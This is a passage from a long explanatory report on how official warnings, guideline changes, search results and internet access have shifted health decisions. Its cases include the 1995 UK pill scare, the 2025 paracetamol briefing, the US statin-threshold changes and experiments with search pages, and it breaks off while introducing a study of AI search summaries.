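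Some patients had since moved to practices that did not use SystmOne. The NHS's data agency traced them and sent each new practice the patient's NHS number with the old and new scores. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) dates these messages to 16 and 29 June 2016, within three weeks of the announcement that TPP had fixed the fault.

GPs were slow to act on the lists. Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports a warning from NHS England that about half of the SystmOne practices had not opened theirs. GPs complained about the extra work, and TPP eventually agreed to fund a payment of £6.50 for each patient reviewed. The scheme began only in February 2017 and gave practices until the end of October, more than 16 months after the fix, to start any treatment patients needed.

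Some of the old decisions were also impossible to reconstruct. The new scores used each patient's latest data, so a score could have risen partly because the patient was several years older. The problem was worse for patients already taking a statin, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new score. If the result was now below 10%, nobody could tell whether the patient had never needed the statin or was at low risk because of it. NHS England advised GPs to explain this and let the patient choose between staying on the drug and trying to stop, with a new risk score every year.

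### A more accurate calculator and an old threshold

Doctors in the US had used the pooled cohort equations to estimate heart risk since 2013, and guidelines recommended a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* that the equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%. In November 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, the PREVENT equations, which draw on data from more than three million adults. Unlike the older equations, they include kidney function and do not use race.

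PREVENT gave nearly everyone a lower risk score than the old equations had, even though their health hadn't changed. Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), used both methods to calculate scores for participants in a national survey that includes blood tests, then scaled the results up to the US population. Among adults aged 40 to 79 with no history of heart attack, stroke or heart failure, the average ten-year risk was 9.0% with the old equations and 4.6% with PREVENT.

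If guidelines had kept the threshold at 7.5%, the number of adults taking or eligible for a statin would have fallen by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. About 37,000 people would have gained eligibility, an estimate based on only four survey participants. The team counted everyone already on a statin as eligible under both formulas. When it modelled them as untreated, the number who would lose eligibility rose to 19.4 million. Another analysis, summarised by UPMC (2024), found that the number of adults for whom guidelines would recommend a statin would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

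Diao's team then estimated what this would do to people's health. Only 40.5% of the people who qualify for a preventive statin take one, so 14.3 million fewer recommendations would mean about 5.8 million fewer people on the drug. Their typical ten-year risk was 5.3% according to PREVENT, and a statin cuts the risk by about a quarter. Multiplying these gives

5.78 million × 0.053 × 0.25 ≈ 77,000

additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Some people would also lose eligibility for blood pressure drugs, which brought the total to 107,000. On the other hand, statins cause diabetes in about one user in a hundred, so roughly 58,000 people would avoid it. Per 1,000 people who went without a statin, that is about 13 more heart attacks or strokes and 10 fewer cases of diabetes.

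These figures do not show that PREVENT is a worse calculator. If its scores are right, many people who lose their recommendation never had a risk above 7.5%. But statins also prevent heart attacks at lower levels of risk, so the case for treating these people does not depend only on that number. The 107,000 events are projected to result from applying the old calculator's threshold to PREVENT's scores. Unlike the SystmOne error, where wrong scores put patients at risk, this change could have led to more heart attacks through more accurate scores.

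### What the guidelines did with the threshold

Guideline writers had time to respond, because PREVENT was public more than two years before the main cholesterol guideline adopted it. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline switched to PREVENT and adjusted its threshold at the same time. Spitz's team found that, as a result, the number of people who qualified for treatment barely changed.

The cholesterol guideline followed in March 2026 and changed much more. Under the new rules, which Khan and Eaton set out in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and may reasonably offer one between 3% and 5% after discussing it with the patient. They may also offer one to some people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their level of LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, is fairly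 high.

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the calculator from that of the threshold. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% removed 10.4 million people from the group that took a statin or had a firm recommendation for one. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million, leaving a net loss of 3.0 million. If the weaker recommendations, which call a statin "reasonable", also count, the group grew by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, mainly because of the new 30-year rule. Whether the guideline reduces or increases statin use therefore depends on how doctors treat these weaker recommendations.

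Other teams that counted the weaker recommendations also found large increases. Patient Care Online's *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline Expands Statin Eligibility to 21.5 Million More US Adults* (2026) reports that one analysis in the medical journal JAMA put the number of newly eligible adults at 21.5 million. ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports another estimate of nearly 25 million. Spitz and colleagues' figure of 11.2 million is much lower, but their sample represented only 77.8 million adults, compared with 180 million in Diao's. As a share of the people studied, their increase was larger than Diao's, at 14.5 percentage points against 11.6.

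The people who became eligible have less to gain from treatment than those who already were. In the JAMA analysis, their average ten-year risk was 3.1%, about half that of people who qualified under both guidelines. An earlier study covered by HCPLive (2025) found that treatment would lower ten-year risk by less than two percentage points in people whose risk was between 3% and 5%. The JAMA analysis did not model heart attacks or strokes, so it provides no figure to compare with the projected 107,000. Patients learn their score when they next see a doctor, so 20 million people will not start a statin at once. The change will be spread over years, and many will decline the drug.

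The new calculator affected Black and white adults differently. The share of Black adults who took a statin or had a firm recommendation for one fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points among white adults. When weaker recommendations are included, the share rose by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 among white adults. Diao's team thinks the difference probably arose because the new formula leaves out race, while the old equations had assigned Black patients a higher risk. Black Americans die of heart disease more often than white Americans and are less likely to receive recommended preventive statins, and the researchers warned that this gap in treatment could widen.

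## The 1995 pill warning and the 2025 paracetamol briefing

A public warning can reach a whole country in a day, unlike the new American statin guideline. On 19 October 1995 the British government warned that seven brands of contraceptive pill carried twice the blood clot risk of other brands. On 22 September 2025 President Trump urged pregnant women to avoid paracetamol, the painkiller Americans call acetaminophen or Tylenol, because of a supposed link with autism. Medical records from the weeks before and after each announcement let researchers measure how much behaviour changed.

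### A doubled risk of a rare clot

The combined contraceptive pill slightly raises a woman's risk of venous thromboembolism, a clot that forms in a vein and can kill if it travels to the lungs. In 1995 about 1.5 million British women, half of all pill users, took one of seven "third-generation" brands, according to The Pharma Letter's *Panic follows UK's oral contraceptive warning*. These contained the newer hormones gestodene or desogestrel, while second-generation pills contained older ones such as levonorgestrel. The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government, had seen three studies in which women on the newer pills had about twice as many clots as women on the older ones. Guillebaud (1995), in *Advising women on which pill to take*, pointed out that the studies were still unpublished, so most doctors could not check them. He also thought their agreement across different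 populations was hard to dismiss.

"Twice the risk" is a relative risk, one rate divided by another, so it doesn't show how common the clots are. *Risk Communication*, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, puts the rates at 3 clots among 20,000 women on second-generation pills and 6 among 20,000 on third-generation pills, or 15 and 30 per 100,000. The relative risk is 30 ÷ 15 = 2, but the absolute risk rises by only 15 in 100,000, about one extra clot for every 6,700 women. Women who took no pill had about 10 clots per 100,000. Pregnant women had 60, so a woman who gave up a third-generation pill and became pregnant doubled her risk.

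Gigerenzer (2009) argues in *Making sense of health statistics* that women would not have panicked if the committee and the press had given the absolute figures. That is plausible, but the committee also had reason to consider the total. If 1.5 million women each faced an extra yearly risk of 15 in 100,000, the newer pills caused about 225 additional clots a year. That was a good reason for doctors to prescribe something else, but not for women to stop taking their pills in the middle of a pack.

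### How the news overtook the letter

The health department sent about 190,000 letters to GPs, pharmacists and directors of public health. Calman (1995), the government's Chief Medical Officer, wrote in *Anatomy of a Pill scare* that he had meant doctors to have the letter on the morning of 19 October, but one recipient apparently told broadcasters early that day, before all the doctors had received it. The official advice was to finish the current course and see a doctor before it ended. Jury (1996), in *Pill safety scare ‘led to panic and 800 extra abortions’*, reported that patients besieged surgeries with calls about an announcement that many doctors had not yet seen.

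Some women acted on the news without waiting for an appointment. A 31-year-old told The Independent that she had stopped taking the pill three or four days before the end of her pack because of the publicity and because she couldn't get in to see her doctor. She switched to condoms, became pregnant within weeks and had an abortion in December.

### Why the measures of the response differ

The clearest change was in the type of pill. Farmer, Williams and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of 1995 pill scare on rates of venous thromboembolism*, found that third-generation brands fell from 53% of combined pill use before the warning to 14% after it. Martin, Hilton and Kerry (1997), in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, found that most of this drop happened within six months. At 100 general practices, the third-generation share of pill users fell from 53.4% to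 18.1%, while the second-generation share rose from 20.1% to 48.4%.

Overall pill use hardly changed. Martin's team found that the proportion of women aged 16 to 50 with a prescription for any pill fell by 3.5%. The Pharma Letter's *Sharp fall in pill spend after UK scare* (1996) reports that national prescription volume stayed the same, while spending fell from £12.4 million to £9.5 million a quarter because the older pills were cheaper.

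Surveys of women gave far more alarming numbers. The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that runs abortion clinics, reported that 41% of women had stopped taking the pill immediately and that 61% had not finished their course. Jury does not say who was surveyed. If the charity asked its own patients, 41% is much too high for pill users in general, because women who stopped and became pregnant were the most likely to come to a clinic. Sally Hope, a family doctor in Oxford, found that 12% of the pill users at her practice stopped on the day of the warning, according to The Independent. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, describes a national study that found that one in twenty may have stopped.

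Prescription records miss most short gaps. A woman who left her pack unfinished on 19 October and collected an older brand three weeks later appears only to have switched brands. Martin and his colleagues found that women already on the pill were no more likely than in the previous year to be without a prescription six months later. The Oxford figure of 12% and the 3.5% fall can both be right, since many women stopped for a few days or weeks and then started again.

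Even short gaps in pill use were enough to cause many pregnancies. If the seven brands had half the market, about three million women were on the pill, and 30,000 pregnancies would result if only 1% of them conceived. Some may have conceived without deciding to stop. Martin's team warned that the pill can fail if a woman changes brands without following the correct procedure.

### Counting the extra pregnancies

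Conceptions vary with the season and had been falling for years, so a simple comparison of the months before and after October 1995 could mislead. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, a discussion paper, dealt with this by using the previous year as a guide:

effect of the warning = (change across October 1995) − (change across October 1994)

For example, if conceptions normally fell by 2% between summer and winter but rose by 5% in 1995, the estimated effect would be about 7%. The actual model also allowed for the mother's age and for seasonal patterns that differ between age groups. The estimated rise in conceptions over the five months after the warning was 7.4% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 10.7%). Abortions rose by 9.5% and births by 6.9%.

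The team ran the same calculation for October 1996 and October 1997, when there was no warning, and found no significant change. For October 1993 it found increases of up to 2%, which suggests how large the method's errors can be. A simple before-and-after model put the rise in conceptions at 5.7% rather than 7.4%, so the choice of comparison changed the estimate by about a quarter, even though the warning was sudden and the national data were good.

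The warning affected some groups of women more than others. Conceptions rose by 8% to 11% among women under 30, but by only 2.8% among those aged 36 and over, a rise that could be due to chance. Births rose by 10% among women outside the labour force. The average does not show these differences, and neither would any measure of how many people a message reached.

Other estimates count pregnancies instead of percentages. Ferriman (1999), in *Health*, gives nearly 30,000 unintended pregnancies, about as many as the national study.

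| Source | Extra conceptions | Extra abortions |
|---|---|---|
| National study described by Laurance | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, for the following year | 26,000 (3.3%) | 13,600 (almost 9%) |
| Ferriman | nearly 30,000 | 14,000 |
| Del Bono and colleagues, for five months | 7.4% | 9.5% |

The 3.3% and 7.4% figures are roughly consistent because they cover different periods. If 26,000 conceptions are 3.3% of a year's total, that total is about 790,000, and 7.4% of five months' worth is about 24,000. But Del Bono's team found a rise of nearly 8% when it followed conceptions for eight months, which would mean about 41,000 extra conceptions. The warning probably led to between 25,000 and 40,000. The share that ended in abortion is less certain. Del Bono and her colleagues put it at a quarter or a little less, but Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's figures imply more than half.

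The reported cost of the abortions to the NHS is a small example of how an error gets copied. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer put it at about £46 million. Gigerenzer's own article gives £4–6 million, or roughly £300 to £450 per abortion, so the larger figure is probably missing a dash.

### Whether the newer pills really were riskier

The mass switch gave researchers a way to test the warning. If third-generation pills double the risk and their share falls from 53% to 14%, the average risk among pill users should fall too. Taking the risk on an older pill as 1, the average goes from

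0.53 × 2 + 0.47 × 1 = 1.53

to

0.14 × 2 + 0.86 × 1 = 1.14,

a drop of about a quarter. Farmer's team looked for that drop in a large database of British GP records and found no significant change in the rate of clots. It concluded that the newer pills did not carry twice the risk.

This test works only if the women on the pill, and the other influences on their risk, stayed much the same. Later in 2000 Hershel Jick and his colleagues published a second analysis of the same database, which the Guttmacher Institute summarised in 2001. They included only third-generation pills and pills containing levonorgestrel, whereas Farmer's team had included every kind of combined pill. They also matched each woman who had a clot with up to six pill users of the same age at the same practice, and adjusted for weight, smoking and how long each woman had taken the pill. The odds of a clot were 2.3 times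 as high on third-generation pills. The ratio was similar before the warning (2.2) and after it (2.8).

Jick's team also estimated that 44 women in its data would have had clots between 1996 and 1999 if nobody had changed pills. The actual number was 35. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a count of 44 typically varies by six or seven through chance. The study's direct comparison of matched women is much stronger evidence, and Kaye, Vasilakis-Scaramozza and colleagues, who worked with Jick, cited it when Farmer's group criticised the study. Del Bono's paper, published eleven years after both studies, nevertheless treated Farmer's result as having disproved the risk.

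Official bodies disagreed too. In April 1996 the European Union's medicines committee recommended no change in how doctors used the pills, and the Dutch authorities agreed, according to The Pharma Letter's *CPMP reaffirms third generation pill safety*. At the end of 1997 a World Health Organization group concluded that the newer pills probably carried a small additional risk, according to the New Zealand regulator Medsafe (1998). Women in neighbouring countries therefore heard different advice about the same drug for years.

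Britain softened its position on 7 April 1999, after a review by the Medicines Commission, another advisory body. Doctors were to tell women about the "very small risks", but each woman would decide with her doctor which type to take. Ferriman quotes rates of 25 clots per 100,000 women on third-generation pills and 15 on the older ones, a ratio of about 1.7. The government had changed its advice to women much more than its view of the risk.

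The warning was therefore probably right about the clots, but the way it was announced still harmed women. Ann Furedi, then director of the Birth Control Trust, objected that pregnancy is twice as likely to cause a clot as the pills in question. That is true for each woman but not for the total number of clots, because far more women changed pills than became pregnant. If the third-generation share fell by 35 percentage points among three million users, about a million women changed pills. At 15 fewer clots per 100,000 women, that prevents roughly 150 a year, while thirty thousand extra pregnancies would cause about 18. *CSM should rethink its approach for such announcements* (Stewart-Brown and Pyper, 1996) cites an estimate that announcing the risk before publication prevented 80 clots and one death. Stewart-Brown and Pyper criticised how the committee had communicated the risk, not the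 timing, and the thousands of unwanted pregnancies strongly support their criticism.

### The White House briefing on paracetamol

Thirty years later, a more prominent source issued a warning with much weaker evidence behind it. At the White House, President Trump announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, would notify doctors of a link between paracetamol in pregnancy and autism. He advised pregnant women to take it only if they couldn't "tough it out". He and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also recommended leucovorin, a form of folic acid used alongside some cancer treatments, for autistic children.

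The best evidence contradicted the briefing's claim of a link between paracetamol and autism. Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted after Trump falsely linked the medicine* (2026) describes a Swedish study of nearly 2.5 million children. When a mother had taken paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, the two siblings had the same risk of autism. Fever can harm a fetus, and ibuprofen, the obvious alternative, is not considered safe in pregnancy. The largest trial of leucovorin for autism had only 77 children, and the journal retracted it in January 2026. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists immediately reaffirmed that paracetamol was safe, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*.

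Jeremy Faust of Harvard and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured the response in a letter to The Lancet in March 2026. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* reports that they used Cosmos, a database of records from more than 1,600 US hospitals and 37,000 clinics. Their interrupted time series based its trend on the three months before the briefing, according to ScienceBlog, and ran to 7 December. They divided the number of orders doctors placed by the number the model predicted, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

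HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing* (2026) reports that paracetamol orders for pregnant women in emergency departments were 10% lower than expected. They were 16% lower in the first month, with a low point of 20% below expected in the third week. New outpatient prescriptions for leucovorin among children aged 5 to 17 were 71% higher than expected, and in the second week they more than doubled.

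As with the pill, relative changes hide the absolute ones. Paracetamol orders fell by 22.5 per 1,000 visits, or about 2,000 fewer orders over 88,857 visits by pregnant women. Leucovorin prescriptions rose by 17.5 per 100,000 visits, or about 1,500 more prescriptions over 8.6 million visits. The 10% fall in paracetamol orders therefore involved more treatment decisions than the 71% rise in leucovorin prescriptions, which was large in percentage terms because few children had been taking the drug beforehand. Both counts cover only the hospitals and clinics in the database.

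A shortage of paracetamol, or a change in how hospitals recorded it, could also have lowered the number of orders. Faust and Barnett checked 853,216 emergency visits by women who were not pregnant and found no significant change. Leucovorin use also rose mainly among the children Trump and Kennedy had talked about. Children with an autism diagnosis received 72% of the prescriptions but made up 4% of the children in the data. This kind of analysis cannot prove cause, as Faust and Barnett note, but it is hard to think of another reason why use of both drugs would have changed in these patients in the same weeks.

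The study's main weakness is that it covers only a short period before the briefing. Paracetamol use normally rises in late autumn, and Epocrates, a medical reference service, points out that the model did not allow for this. Some of the recovery after the third week may therefore be seasonal, in which case the briefing's effect lasted longer than it appears. Comparing with the same months in an earlier year, as Del Bono did, would have avoided the problem.

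### Patients or their doctors

The records show whether a doctor ordered paracetamol, but not who decided against it. A woman may have refused the drug, or her doctor may never have offered it. Experts told Scientific American it was probably both. Barnett thought doctors had either changed their minds or given in to pressure from patients. Leucovorin needs a prescription, so a doctor agreed in those cases, whoever raised the idea first.

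Whether patients or doctors caused the fall in orders matters for judging how much protection doctors provide. Doctors may have prevented a larger fall if patients refused the drug and doctors tried to persuade them. But if doctors stopped offering it, they passed the error on to women who had never heard of the briefing. Researchers could learn more about which happened by comparing how far orders fell among doctors who treated similar patients at the same hospital.

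The study does not show what the women took instead, if anything, or whether they took paracetamol at home, where most people use it without a doctor's order. Psychiatric News' *Trump spoke about autism doctors apparently listened* notes that the analysis did not cover health outcomes. Harm from untreated fevers or riskier painkillers is therefore plausible but unmeasured. For the 1995 pill warning in Britain, researchers could use official counts of births and abortions.

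### Speed, size and persistence

Both responses began almost immediately. Some British women stopped taking the pill on the day of the warning, and American orders for paracetamol fell furthest in the third week. But British conceptions did not rise visibly until about January 1996, and the births came later, so anyone who checked the warning's effects after a month would have seen little harm.

The British change was much larger. The share of pill users on the newer brands fell by two-thirds or more, compared with a 10% fall in American paracetamol orders. One reason is that British women could switch to an older pill that prevents pregnancy just as well, while pregnant women with a fever had no equally safe alternative to paracetamol. The British warning also had more authority because it came from the country's drug safety committee, whereas the American one came from a politician whom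 doctors' professional bodies contradicted the same day. Two cases are too few to tell how much each reason mattered.

The switch between pills also lasted. In Jick's data, third-generation brands had 63% of the market they shared with levonorgestrel pills before the warning and 18% from 1996 to 1999, even though European regulators had recommended no change. A woman content with her new pill has little reason to ask for the old one back. Confidence in the pill as a whole fell too. According to Furedi, the proportion of women who said they would never consider taking it rose from a quarter in 1993 to a third a year after the scare. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reports that after a similar scare in the Netherlands in 1977, contraceptive use and abortions took five years to return to their earlier levels.

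The American effect faded faster, at least for paracetamol. Orders were 16% below expectation in the first month but averaged 10% below over eleven weeks, so they were only about 6% or 7% below in the remaining seven. By the same arithmetic, leucovorin prescriptions were still nearly 60% above expectation in those seven weeks. Each emergency visit involves a new decision about paracetamol, so old habits can return quickly, while a parent who hopes leucovorin will help an autistic child may keep asking for it. The data end in early December 2025, too soon to know whether either change lasted.

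### The message and its news coverage

Both studies estimated the combined effect of an official message and everything that followed from it, including headlines, conversations with friends and the reactions of other experts.

In the British case, women's behaviour helps somewhat to separate the effects of the official advice from those of the news coverage. The committee advised women to finish their pack and see a doctor, and most of those who switched brands seem to have done roughly that. Those who stopped overnight went against the advice, often before their doctor had read the letter. The official advice therefore probably caused much of the lasting change in prescriptions, while hearing about a doubled risk on the radio probably led to many of the unwanted pregnancies. The division is not exact, because patients who had seen the news also asked their doctors for a different pill.

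The influences on behaviour after the American briefing are harder to separate, since it was a media event from the start. The government also announced a change to paracetamol's label. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tylenol Use in Pregnant Women in Emergency Departments Fell* (2026) reports that the FDA followed up with a label for leucovorin, listing it as a possible treatment for a rare folate deficiency in the brain. Some doctors may have responded to that label rather than to the speech. News reports of Trump's claim often included the obstetricians' objections, so the coverage may have both spread the message and weakened it.

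To isolate the effect of the message, researchers would need a source that changed its advice without publicity, or a region that the news did not reach. Governments sometimes change advice by editing a web page, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with its page on vaccines and autism in 2025, but journalists notice that too. A change in a chatbot's answer may get no coverage, in which case fewer people would hear of it in the first week, and those who did would be less likely to hear anyone object.

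## How search results and internet access change health decisions

In a laboratory, researchers can change the advice people see without the publicity that surrounded the pill warning and the paracetamol briefing. Several teams have given people different search results for the same health question and compared their answers. Others have studied real patients, using the uneven spread of fast internet connections.

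### Changing the page of results

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 university students whether ten treatments work, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. According to Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment, five of the ten work and five don't. The students could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive, but that was wrong for all ten. They answered two questions without help. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten search results, of which either eight were correct and two incorrect, or the reverse.

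Students were right 43% of the time without search results, 65% with mostly correct results and 23% with mostly incorrect ones. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so students shown mostly incorrect results did worse than chance. The table also gives the share of harmful answers, which were the opposite of the truth.

| Search results | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
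|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly incorrect, top two incorrect | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect, top one correct | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly correct, top two incorrect | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct, top one correct | 70% | 6% |

The order of the results mattered less than how many of them were correct. On pages with mostly correct results, accuracy was 11 points higher when the top result was correct, but this gap could be due to chance. On pages with mostly incorrect results, a correct top result made no difference to accuracy. The most extreme case was the question of whether cinnamon helps diabetes. Half of the students who saw no search results correctly said that it does not, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results did.

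In *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) reanalysed which pages each student had clicked on. Students' answers were more closely related to the last page they opened than to the first. When most results were wrong, students who finished on a correct page were right 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who finished on an incorrect one. This does not prove that the last page changed their minds, because students chose what to open, and some may have stopped once a page confirmed what they already believed.

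White and Hassan, whose work Pogacar's team built on, had found that about 81% of a major search engine's top results for treatment questions reported that the treatment helped, and only 7% reported that it did not. An ordinary page of results for a useless treatment could therefore be as misleading as the pages in the experiment.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the error correlation ρ among people who use the same search engine. Suppose the engine returns mostly incorrect results for half of all treatment questions and mostly correct results for the other half, and everyone who asks a given question sees the same kind of page. People are then wrong 77% of the time on one half of the questions and 35% on the other, for an average of 56%. Each rate is 21 points from the average, so

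ρ = 0.21² ÷ (0.56 × 0.44) ≈ 0.18

If each person instead got a good or a bad page at random, the average would still be 56%, but the search engine would add no correlation between people's answers. At ρ = 0.18, the share of wrong answers among a million people who ask the same question varies as much as it would among five or six people answering independently. The correlation is well below 1 because students opened different links and some already knew the answer.

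### Letting people search for themselves

Pogacar's students could not run their own searches, so anyone shown a bad page could not look for a better one. Setayesh Ghajar (2023), in *Evaluating the Ability of Commercial Search Engines to Help People*, a thesis from the same university, removed this restriction. Sixty participants, most of them students, judged 12 treatments. For eight of these, they could search freely, using live results from Google or Bing.

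Searching raised overall accuracy from 39% to 59%, but nearly all of the gain came from treatments that work. For those, accuracy rose from 49% to 85%, and harmful answers fell from 20% to 1%. For treatments that don't work, accuracy rose only from 29% to 33%. When participants had to choose between yes and no, 68% of those without a search engine correctly rejected the ineffective treatments, compared with 62% of those with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

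The search results seem to have made people more likely to answer yes. Participants gave that answer 44% of the time without a search engine and 65% of the time with one, although only half the treatments worked. They had all worded their own searches, but this variety did little to protect them from an error that ran through the search results. The participants were also unusually diligent, because Setayesh Ghajar replaced 38 people who had mostly skipped the search or pasted in the question word for word. The exact percentages may no longer hold, since Google now puts an AI summary above many health results.

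Most parents have to decide whether to vaccinate their children. In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs and Attitudes*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) built versions of Google that returned different mixes of pro- and anti-vaccination websites. People who saw only pro-vaccination sites knew the most about vaccination afterwards. The more anti-vaccination sites the results contained, the less people knew and the more they feared side effects. These changes did not seem to depend on how credible people thought the sites were. However, the experiments measured beliefs straight after a search and did not track whether anyone later refused a vaccine.

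The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Pogacar's students pretended to have a question about each treatment and received $15 whether or not their answers were right. They were not making real treatment decisions, such as whether to rely on cinnamon for their own diabetes. A real patient might search for longer, or ask a doctor or pharmacist before acting, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm. But a sick person may have more reason to believe a hopeful result. Pogacar and colleagues describe Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer, whose family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on an experimental treatment. He had found the hospital through the search engine Baidu, apparently in an advertisement. The treatment did not help, and he died in 2016.

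### Caesareans and the distance to the telephone exchange

Medical records show what people did when they faced real decisions. But people with fast internet tend to be richer and better educated, which also affects their use of health care. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2020) uses the layout of England's telephone network to avoid this problem.

In the 2000s most English homes with broadband received it through copper telephone wires. The signal weakens along the wire, so a home 3 kilometres from its telephone exchange had a much slower connection than one a kilometre away. Engineers had designed the network in the 1930s for voice calls. The exchanges serve irregularly shaped areas, so two neighbouring streets can belong to different exchanges, one close and one distant.

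The team found 1,209 pairs of neighbouring areas, each with about 600 households, where this was the case. The average distance to the exchange was 1.7 kilometres on one side of the boundary and 3.2 kilometres on the other. Mothers on both sides were similar in nearly every respect the team could measure, and 97.5% of them gave birth in the same set of hospitals, so differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain a difference in their treatment.

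Broadband was rare before 2005 and spread quickly afterwards. The team therefore took the change in the caesarean rate near the exchange and subtracted the change far from it, much as Del Bono's team had done with successive years in the pill study. In 2000 the rate was about 21% in both groups. After broadband spread, it rose by 0.52 percentage points more near the exchange than far from it, a relative increase of 2.5%. Among first-time mothers the difference was 1.36 points, or 6%. The paper's abstract describes the 6% as a rise in planned caesareans, but the figure includes emergency ones. Among all mothers, planned caesareans alone rose by 3.9%, while the change in emergency caesareans was small enough to be due to chance. This pattern fits a change in what mothers asked for, since they have little say in an emergency. These figures probably understate the effect of broadband, because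 many homes far from the exchange had it too.

The effect came mainly from first-time mothers in poorer areas, whose rate rose by 2.2 points. Women who had already given birth showed no clear change. First-time mothers look for more information than other mothers do. In a national survey, 49% of them had used pregnancy websites and blogs outside the NHS, compared with 39% of mothers who had given birth before.

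A caesarean cost the NHS at least £1,619 more than an uncomplicated vaginal birth, and the team put the total extra cost at about £6.5 million a year. The study found no change in the health of mothers or babies, including injuries during birth, low birth weight and stillbirth, but some of these outcomes are so rare that it could have missed a small change. Hospital records of a birth also leave out complications in a later pregnancy and benefits that a mother may value, such as avoiding labour pain or knowing the date of the birth.

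Some mothers may have learned for the first time that they could ask for a caesarean, so the increase doesn't prove that mothers were misinformed. By the end of the period, mothers in poorer areas were having caesareans almost as often as those in richer areas, where they had always been more common. Nobody knows what the mothers read, so the study can't show whether they made informed choices or errors.

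### Better hospitals and fewer vaccinations

Broadband seems to have benefited older Americans more clearly. In *Broadband Internet Access and Health Outcomes*, Van Parys and Brown (2023) studied about three million hip and knee replacements between 1999 and 2008 among patients with Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Broadband reached different postal areas in different years, so the researchers could compare how patients' results changed as each area gained access.

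When an area went from no broadband provider to four or more, patients became 5.7% less likely to return to hospital within 30 days of the operation. About 6% of patients returned at the start of the period, so the drop was roughly three patients per 1,000. Much of the improvement came from patients choosing better hospitals. Results also improved for colonoscopies, which patients can plan, but not measurably for heart attacks and strokes, which leave no time to compare hospitals. This contrast makes it less likely that results improved because areas with broadband had healthier people or better medicine.

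There seem to be too few new internet users to explain the whole 5.7% fall in readmissions. In a smaller survey of Medicare patients, living in an area with broadband raised internet use by only about 3.6 percentage points. If these new users had the same risk of readmission as everyone else, readmissions would have fallen by about 3.6% even if none of them had ever returned to hospital. The rest may have come from faster connections for people already online, relatives searching on a patient's behalf, or better hospitals. Van Parys and Brown estimate that broadband accounted for 16% of the overall improvement in results by 2008, with 10 points coming from patients' choices and 6 from better hospitals.

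For vaccination, internet access appears to have done harm. In 2012 an Italian court ruled that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused a child's autism, but an appeal court later overturned the decision. Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019), in *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, compared regions with more and less access to online news, before and after the 2012 ruling. They found that the spread of the false claim lowered childhood vaccination rates, and not only for MMR. Italy has only 20 regions, so some other difference between well-connected and poorly connected ones could account for part of the fall. The internet helped spread a specific claim from the court ruling, whereas no single piece of news set off the rise in caesareans in the English study.

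### Many sources or one ranking

The broadband studies found effects in different directions because fast internet gave people many sources. A pregnant woman in 2006 could read a newspaper story about a celebrity's planned caesarean, an official page on the risks of surgery and a forum where mothers described giving birth. The estimates combine the effects of all of these and of anything else a better connection made easier, such as contacting a doctor.

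A search engine's ranking determined which of these sources many people saw first, but the studies cannot isolate its effect. Mothers on both sides of a boundary could use the same search engines, and comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affected both equally. If Google had put a false claim about caesareans at the top of everyone's results, the study would have detected only the extra harm that occurred because mothers near the exchange searched more. Researchers faced the same difficulty with infant sleeping position.

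Broadband may even have made the advice mothers received more varied. In the national survey, 79% of first-time mothers had read the NHS pregnancy book, a source far more uniform than the web. So the rise in caesareans is better evidence of what happens when people move away from shared advice than when they all adopt it. To measure how a ranking affects real decisions, a search company would have to show different results to randomly chosen users or towns, and researchers would have to link them to medical records. Deliberately showing some people worse search results for health questions would also be hard to justify.

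### An AI answer above the links

An AI summary gives everyone who sees it the same few sentences before they choose a link. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested what happens when those sentences are wrong. They randomly assigned 261 adults to one of three versions of a search page and asked each person one yes-or-no question, about melatonin for jet lag, antioxidants for female infertility or traction for back pain. All three questions had appeared in Pogacar's experiment.

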